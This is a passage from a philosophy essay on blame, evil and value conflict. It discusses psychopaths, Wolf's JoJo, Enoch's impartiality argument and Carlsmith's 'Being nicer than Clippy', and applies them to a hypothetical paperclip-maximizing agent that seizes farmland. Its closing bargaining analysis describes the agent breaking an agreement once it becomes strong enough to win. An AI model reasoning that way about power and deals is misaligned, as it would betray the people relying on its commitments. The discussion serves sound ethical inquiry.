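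To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave society who ignores the local rule that everyone must help hunt down escaped slaves. We would not condemn him for that. But he sees no difference between this rule and the rule against assault, so Levy thinks the psychopath's ignorance excuses him in both cases.

The comparison is not convincing. Refusing to hunt slaves was not wrong, so we don't condemn the man for it, and he does not need his ignorance as an excuse. He also disregards only a rule when he stays at home during the hunt, whereas when he beats someone up he disregards a person who is begging him to stop as well.

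Levy also argues that harming a person is especially serious because it interrupts the life she is trying to lead, and that we can intend this kind of harm only if we understand what it is to have long-term plans. Many psychopaths seem unable to imagine their own past and future vividly. One told an interviewer that he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. Levy concludes that such a man's intention is more like that of someone who hurts an animal. He admits that this does not apply to psychopaths who plan well. Overall, he thinks that many psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, and that some may deserve none.

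Watson, who had once tied responsibility to the values a person acts on, later distinguished two things we might mean by calling someone responsible for an act. We may mean that the act shows what he is like, for instance that he is cruel. Or we may mean that he is accountable to us, so we can demand an apology and resent him if he does not give one. Watson thinks psychopaths can be responsible in the first sense but not the second, because they cannot recognise that other people have any authority to make demands on them.

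Watson knew how uncomfortable this is. In an earlier essay he discussed Robert Harris, who shot two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate the rest of their hamburgers. Harris's parents had treated him brutally, and his sister remembered him as a sweet child. Watson observed that readers who learn about Harris's childhood pity him for it but are still appalled by the man he became. He also noticed that if blame is a way of addressing someone morally, a person who becomes evil enough may be beyond blame.

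David Shoemaker also separates several kinds of responsibility, and thinks psychopaths lack the kind that makes resentment appropriate. He imagines visitors from another planet who think it terribly wrong to walk on grass, because of what it is like for the grass. We could learn their rule and obey it, but we could not see why walking on grass was wrong. If we sometimes forgot and cut across a lawn, their resentment would seem unfair. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths are in a similar position when it comes to other people's feelings.

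### The case for blaming

Scanlon thinks that an agent can be to blame even if it cannot understand why its act was wrong. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argues that to blame someone is to judge that his attitudes towards others damage his relations with them, and to change your own attitude to him accordingly. If a friend mocks you behind your back, for example, you may stop confiding in him. A man who thinks that your pain is no reason not to hurt you has damaged his relations with you, even if he could not have thought otherwise.

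The American philosopher Matthew Talbert has applied a similar idea to psychopaths, whom he contrasts with wild animals. A bear that mauls a hiker does not judge that the hiker's life is unimportant, because it makes no judgements about reasons. A psychopath does make such judgements. He knows that his victim will suffer but treats this as no reason to stop, and Talbert thinks this is enough to show contempt for her. She can resent that contempt even if he will never understand what is wrong with it.

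Talbert sees blame partly as protest, so he thinks it does not need to change anyone's mind. Williams, by contrast, thinks blame works through a person's wish for other people's respect. It makes sense for a prisoner to curse a guard who speaks no language she knows, even though he will never answer.

A defender of Talbert can also explain why Shoemaker's visitors should not resent us for stepping on grass. We have good evidence that grass doesn't mind, whereas the psychopath knows that his victim does. But this reply works only as far as he understands her suffering. If other people's fear is as obscure to him as the feelings of grass are to us, he may be showing less contempt than Talbert thinks. One rapist told an interviewer that he knew his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because he had not found it unpleasant to be scared himself.

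Scanlon and Talbert explain well why victims resent psychopaths, and Watson and Shoemaker explain well why arguing with a psychopath feels futile. The two pairs disagree partly about what blame is. If blame only registers and protests against an attitude, we can blame the psychopath. If it also demands that he recognise what he has done, the demand is fair only if he is able to recognise it.

### The psychopath, JoJo and the paperclip agent

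The table applies each view to three agents. One is a psychopath who knows that people condemn mugging but cannot see his victim's fear as a reason to stop.

| View | The psychopath | JoJo | The paperclip agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Levy | Less to blame than an ordinary mugger, perhaps not at all | Less to blame, if he cannot see his victims' suffering as a moral reason | Hardly to blame, if at all |
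| Watson and Shoemaker | Cruel, but not accountable | Cruel, and accountable only if he can still recognise other people's claims | Not accountable |
| Scanlon and Talbert | To blame | To blame | To blame if it judges that the farmers' lives do not count |

JoJo may be easier to reach than the psychopath. He loves his father, so he can presumably feel for other people, and he might see his victims differently if he spent a year among them. Wolf describes him as unable to see that he is doing wrong, but a real dictator's son might just never have tried to see it. A psychopath who would take Yudkowsky's pill may also be easier to reach, since he already has some concern we could appeal to.

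We may pity Harris or JoJo because another upbringing might have made them decent, but the paperclip agent never had any moral concern to lose, and nobody made it worse than it would otherwise have been. It is also unclear whether it makes judgements about reasons. If it only predicts how many paperclips each plan will produce and picks the plan that will produce the most, it is more like Talbert's bear. If it considers the farmers' deaths and concludes that they are no reason to stop, Talbert can blame it as he blames the psychopath. The farmers might have trouble telling which it is doing, since it digs up the wheat either way.

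### What does "evil" add?

Philosophers disagree about whether an evil person must be blameworthy. Claudia Card's *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002) defines evils as foreseeable, intolerable harms that result from culpable wrongdoing. By that definition, if Wolf is right that JoJo is not to blame, the torture he orders is terrible but not an evil.

Other accounts look at the person's character. Colin McGinn, in *Ethics, Evil, and Fiction* (1997), described an evil character as one that takes pleasure in other people's pain. This fits Caligula, and JoJo too if he enjoys the torture. It does not fit the paperclip agent or a psychopath who hurts people only for their money. Daniel Haybron, in *Moral Monsters and Saints* (2002), proposed that neither an evil person's feelings nor his motives respond to what is morally good. On this account, indifference can be enough to make someone evil, so the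 coldest psychopaths might qualify. The paperclip agent might too, unless only something that can have feelings can have a character.

On McGinn's and Haybron's accounts, the word "evil" describes what someone is like and need not imply that he could have been different. Watson can therefore call Harris evil while doubting that we can hold him accountable. We can also use this to answer people who worry that Wolf excuses the worst people. If JoJo really cannot see what is wrong with torture, we may have to stop resenting him, but we do not have to think better of his character.

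## What may we do about an agent whose goals conflict with ours?

The farmers can put a fence around their wheat without deciding whether the paperclip agent is irrational, evil or to blame. Harman thought we could drive off invaders even if we could not say that it was wrong of them to hurt us. Other responses depend on these judgments. Explaining the facts to the agent helps only if it is mistaken about them, and punishing it makes little sense if it is no more to blame than a bear, though the farmers might still lock it up.

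The verdict that the farmers and the agent merely want different things may seem to weaken the farmers' case for resisting, because it is then unclear why the farmers should get their way. Two people who want different dinners usually compromise, so perhaps the farmers should let the agent dig up half the fields.

### Enoch's argument from impartiality

David Enoch, who invented the shmagent, thinks that we often need not compromise when we disagree about morality, and that this counts against theories on which morality depends on our attitudes. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he compares three kinds of conflict between people who have to act together:

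- Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other would rather see a film. They should take turns or toss a coin. If either insisted, he would be treating his own preference as more important just because it is his.
- Two people have to defuse a bomb. One has good evidence that they should cut the red wire, and she is right. The other thinks they should cut the blue one, which would set the bomb off. She should not agree to toss a coin.
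- Two researchers have to choose how to test a drug. One method would cause dogs serious pain, and the other costs slightly more but would not. The first researcher thinks the pain does not matter morally, and the second thinks it does. Enoch thinks the second may insist on the painless method.

The dispute about the dogs therefore looks more like the one about the bomb than the one about tennis. Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

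1. Suppose that moral judgements only report preferences, of the same sort as a preference for tennis.
2. Then people who disagree about morality merely have conflicting preferences.
3. When people merely have conflicting preferences, they should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong for either to stand their ground.
4. So it is wrong to stand one's ground in a moral conflict.
5. But in some moral conflicts, such as the one about the dogs, one may stand one's ground.
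6. So moral judgements do not only report preferences.

Enoch admits that the principle about preferences has many exceptions. He also sets aside moral disputes in which the disagreement should make you doubt your own view, or in which insisting would have seriously bad consequences. He thinks a similar argument works against expressivism and many theories on which moral truths depend on our responses. He exempts constitutivist theories, which appeal to responses that all agents necessarily share.

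If Enoch is right, farmers who think they and the agent merely have different preferences should toss a coin for the fields. Most people would find that absurd, so they would have to reject either the view that the difference is merely one of preference or the principle that such differences call for compromise.

### Do conflicting preferences call for compromise?

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt the principle that we should be impartial when our preferences conflict with someone else's. A man who has two watches and wants to keep both does not owe one to a man who has none and would like them. Someone who wishes there were more stars in the sky need not try to become neutral because his neighbour likes the sky as it is. Enoch told them that there is always some pressure to compromise, but that stronger considerations often hide it. They see no sign of that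 pressure in the stars example.

Manne and Sobel think the friends should compromise about tennis because both would rather spend the afternoon together than get their own way alone. They then describe a moral dispute with the same feature. Two rescuers agree that saving a child matters most and that they can only do it together, but each thinks a different method would be slightly better morally. If they have argued and still disagree, surely they should toss a coin, even though their disagreement is a moral one.

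Manne and Sobel suggest instead that we may insist on getting our way when it is particularly important that we do, whatever kind of disagreement we are having. They compare this principle with Enoch's in several cases. In one, two volunteers disagree about whether it is morally better to help an amateur film society or to give troubled teenagers tennis lessons. Their disagreement is moral but minor, so neither should insist. In another, a man wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog, and his friend would rather play tennis. The man might fully agree that torturing dogs is wrong, and want to do it for that very reason. They would then have no moral disagreement, but his friend would certainly be entitled to refuse.

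In another of Manne and Sobel's examples, Jack and Jill are a married couple who share their evening meals. Jack wants to start eating shrimp and Jill does not. Manne and Sobel think she may refuse whether she believes eating shrimp is wrong or just finds it disgusting. Being able to veto what goes on our plate matters more than getting to eat everything we like.

The farmers would starve without their wheat, so this principle seems to let them refuse to yield. But the paperclips are also extremely important to the agent, which cares about nothing else. If importance depends only on how much each side cares, the agent may have as good a claim as the farmers. Manne and Sobel allow for impersonal importance, and they accept that a crude subjectivist, who can speak only of what matters to someone, may face a problem from the start.

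### Can expressivists stand their ground?

Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, answers Enoch on behalf of expressivists. He argues that moral attitudes differ psychologically from a taste for tennis and are often what he calls serious negotiating concerns. A person with such a concern endorses it on reflection, resists losing it, considers it very important and tries to get others to share it. An environmentalist may care about preserving wilderness in this way.

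To show that people may stand by such concerns, Sinclair imagines two nations that both claim a small island in the river between them. The island is central to how each nation understands its history, and no fact settles which has the better claim. Sinclair thinks each may still refuse to toss a coin for it. Holding out could also give them time to find a better solution, such as changing international law so that they can share the island.

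Sinclair accepts that on this account both sides may stand their ground. This seems less plausible in the case of the dogs, because the researcher who thinks their pain does not matter may also hold his view seriously and want others to share it. Most people who agree with Enoch about this case probably think that only the dogs' defender may stand firm. The account would also allow a paperclip maximizer to stand its ground when it scolds the farmers for wasting land on wheat.

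This problem is smaller if we count everyone the decision affects. Sepielli, in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, points out that the dog is a third party to the dispute. One person has a weak interest in hurting it and the other has a weak interest in protecting it, but the dog has a very strong interest in not being hurt. The impartial solution is therefore to protect the dog. Sepielli adds that we might give a wish to torture little or no weight, because impartiality requires us to count everyone but not every preference. The dispute over the fields likewise affects everyone who needs the wheat to live, and an impartial judge would not toss a coin between all their lives and one agent's wish.

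A subjectivist could also argue that impartiality depends on what moves a person. A woman who insists on protecting the dog is acting on her own desire, but not because it is hers. She wants the dog to be safe regardless of who else wants it, whereas someone who insists on seeing a film usually wants to enjoy himself. On this view, the woman can insist on protecting the dog and still be impartial. However, the paperclip agent does not favour itself either, since it does not care who owns the paperclips. To exclude it, a subjectivist has to add that impartial people are moved by the welfare of others, and Enoch could ask what makes welfare special if all desires are on a par.

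In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest an answer that does not require moral realism. They say that thinking an act is right already means thinking that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. They propose that moral attitudes help people cooperate when their preferences clash, and a moral judgement could not help them do this if we treated it as just another preference.

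Enoch's argument works well against a theory that treats all preferences alike and offers no other basis for deciding between them. It fails against more careful rivals, which can explain why we should not toss a coin over a dog's pain by how much is at stake and for whom. Enoch anticipates this kind of reply in Marshall's interview with him, *shameless realism goes robust*, where he says that some who reject his realism will insist they can accommodate our right to stand our ground. The farmers can therefore defend their wheat without first deciding whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants.

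### Three Worlds Collide

If each side in a moral conflict may refuse to yield, a powerful agent with strange values could do to us whatever we think we may do to others. Yudkowsky explored this in his science fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), in which a human spaceship meets two alien species.

The first alien species eats most of its own children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. Its ancestors had far more children than they could feed, and parents who refused to eat their share were cheating the rest of the group. Over time, eating babies became the species' model of everything good and unselfish. The aliens are not stupid or confused, and when they discover that humans don't eat their babies, they are appalled and urge us to start.

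The humans soon see that no argument will change the aliens' minds, so they consider using force. They can grant that the aliens reason as well as we do and sincerely believe they are doing right, and still say that the aliens must be stopped because their children are suffering. On Yudkowsky's own theory of the word "right", the humans can also say that eating the children is wrong.

Then the second species of aliens arrives, far more powerful than humans. They have abolished their own suffering and want to abolish everyone else's. They are horrified that humans let their children feel pain they could prevent. The humans reply that some pain and heartbreak belong in a good life, which sounds to these aliens much like the baby-eaters' defence of their customs sounded to us. The aliens do not call the humans irrational either, but they plan to change them for the sake of the children.

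Their plan is a compromise that would change all three species. The baby-eaters would eat their babies only before the babies become conscious. Humans would lose the ability to suffer. In return, humans and the pain-free aliens would produce extra infants and eat them before they become conscious. In one ending, the humans accept. In the other, they blow up a star to cut the aliens off from most human worlds, killing a great many of their own people.

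The humans can't object that a difference in values never justifies force, because they were about to use force for that reason themselves. They could point out that a grazed knee is not comparable to being eaten alive. This is a good reply, since someone can accept force to stop atrocities without accepting it to stop every kind of suffering. But the humans are judging which suffering justifies force by human standards, and the pain-free aliens have different ones.

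A moral realist can say that at least one of the three species is mistaken. But each species would say the mistaken one was another, so a rule that lets whoever is right impose their values would not settle their conflict. They would need rules for living together that do not depend on agreement about what is good.

### Carlsmith on niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith thinks we already have some rules of this kind. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that people should differ from Clippy, a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, both in what they want and in how they treat agents who want something else.

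Carlsmith borrows an example from an interview where Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens. The aliens have something like factory farming, and Fridman would like their society to be different. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not just slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith thinks niceness involves giving some weight to what others want because they want it. He does not think we should give everyone's preferences equal weight, because we would then have to help sadists.

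Niceness is easier to practise with *boundaries*, which divide the world into areas that different people control, such as their bodies, homes and property. Carlsmith imagines people who are kind, obey the law and spend nearly all their money on paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their garages. This is their business, even if we may think it a waste, just as it is a neighbour's business if he spends his evenings drunk, watching bad television. Carlsmith says we should probably leave even a whole civilization of paperclip-makers mostly alone, if they were peaceful and caused no suffering.

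Boundaries do not protect everything that happens inside them. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and Carlsmith thinks we may sometimes cross a border to stop a genocide. The usual justification is that someone inside is violating another person's boundaries. He notes that the humans in Yudkowsky's story use force against the baby-eaters, aliens who hurt their own children, and not against aliens who merely waste resources on paperclips. They also look for ways to preserve the baby-eaters' culture while saving the babies.

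This helps the farmers say what they object to. The agent values something pointless, but it also invades their fields and starves them, so they may defend themselves with force. If it made paperclips on a planet nobody else wanted, they would have no right to attack it, even if they thought its life worthless.

Carlsmith then makes the example harder by supposing that the paperclip collectors are so clever and productive that they come to own most of the world's wealth. They never cheat anyone, and everybody else is richer than before and has plenty of room to live as they like. But most of the resources within humanity's reach will become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs from an invasion. We may compete with the collectors for unclaimed resources, but we are not entitled to treat them as we would treat people trying to kill us.

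If a difference in values were enough to justify force, it would also justify force against many people. In the preceding essay in the series, Carlsmith observes that if people developed their values into consistent theories and pursued them with unlimited power, many of them might want very different worlds. Two utilitarians who defined pleasure slightly differently might each think the other's ideal world nearly worthless. Egoists would disagree even more, since each wants the most for himself. Carlsmith also argues that if we come to share the world with artificial minds that matter morally, we should not exclude them from influence merely because their values differ from ours.

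Carlsmith does not claim to have a complete theory. We would still have to decide how people come to own things, and whether we may tax rich paperclip collectors to help poor staple collectors. We would also need to decide what people owe to those who are starving, because a rule that forbids only theft and violence would not always protect them. Suppose the paperclip collectors lawfully bought all the farmland around a town and kept it covered in paperclips until nobody could afford bread. Carlsmith's example avoids this problem by stipulating that everyone else has plenty.

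He also admits that these rules come from human traditions and so are not neutral. He does not expect every intelligent agent to accept them. The pain-free aliens, for example, might reply that a child has not consented to living in a world with toothache.

### Does cooperation work only where it pays?

Carlsmith gives practical reasons for tolerance as well as moral ones. Secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise use for fighting. Tolerant societies also attract talented people. He mentions the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the American atomic bomb instead of for the Nazis. But he notes that these benefits often depend on the two sides having comparable power.

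An agent that wants only paperclips will respect a boundary only when doing so gets it more paperclips. Being good at reasoning about cooperation would not make it kind. If it met an exact copy of itself, the two might help each other, because each could foresee that the other would make the same choice and that both would end up with more paperclips. It would have no such reason to help farmers who could offer it nothing.

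A numerical example shows how far self-interest leads to peace. Suppose the farmers and the agent dispute 100 units of land. A fight would ruin 20 units, and the winner would take the remaining 80. Each side's expected gain from fighting is 80 units times its chance of winning.

| Agent's chance of winning | What the agent expects from a fight | What the farmers expect from a fight | Share for the agent that both sides would accept |
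|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 99% | 79.2 | 0.8 | 79.2 to 99.2 |

With even odds, an equal split gives each side 50 units, which is 10 more than it expects from fighting. They can agree to this even if each thinks the other's goal is worthless. If the agent would win nine times out of ten, it expects 72 units from a fight and will accept nothing less, so the farmers can keep at most 28. Peace still benefits both sides, because it saves the 20 units that a fight would ruin.

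The calculation leaves out who planted the wheat and whether either side wants the land for food, paperclips or a torture chamber. If Caligula had the agent's army, he could demand the same 72 units. A peace can therefore be rational for both sides even if its terms reflect their power rather than justice.

The example assumes that the value of land is linear, so that 20 units are worth exactly twice as much as 10. This suits an agent that values every paperclip equally, but it may not suit the farmers. Suppose they need at least 30 units to survive. If the agent will leave them no more than 28, they should fight, because they would starve under any deal it accepts and have a one-in-ten chance of winning. Peace would be easier if, for example, the value of land to each side were the square root of the number of units. The agent would then prefer any share above 64.8 units to a nine-in-ten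 chance of 80.

The two sides also have to roughly agree on who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56 units from a fight, and no division of 100 units can give them both that much. They have to trust each other too, which is harder when people overestimate how much their opponents hate them.

Power can also change after they make a deal. Suppose they split the land equally while the odds are even, and the agent later becomes strong enough to win nine times out of ten. It would then expect 72 units from a fight but have only 50, so it would gain by breaking the agreement. If the farmers foresee this, they may attack first. An agent with the niceness Carlsmith describes would keep the agreement even then, and if the farmers could tell that it was nice, they would have less reason to attack. But an agent that keeps an agreement it would gain by breaking does not care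 only about paperclips.

The farmers would face the same temptation if they were the stronger side. Suppose their neighbours were Carlsmith's harmless collectors, who owned half the land, and the farmers could win a war against them nine times out of ten. According to the calculation, the farmers would gain by demanding 72 units. Carlsmith would say that the farmers should leave the collectors' 50 units alone, even though the farmers think paperclips are worthless and nobody could stop them from taking more.
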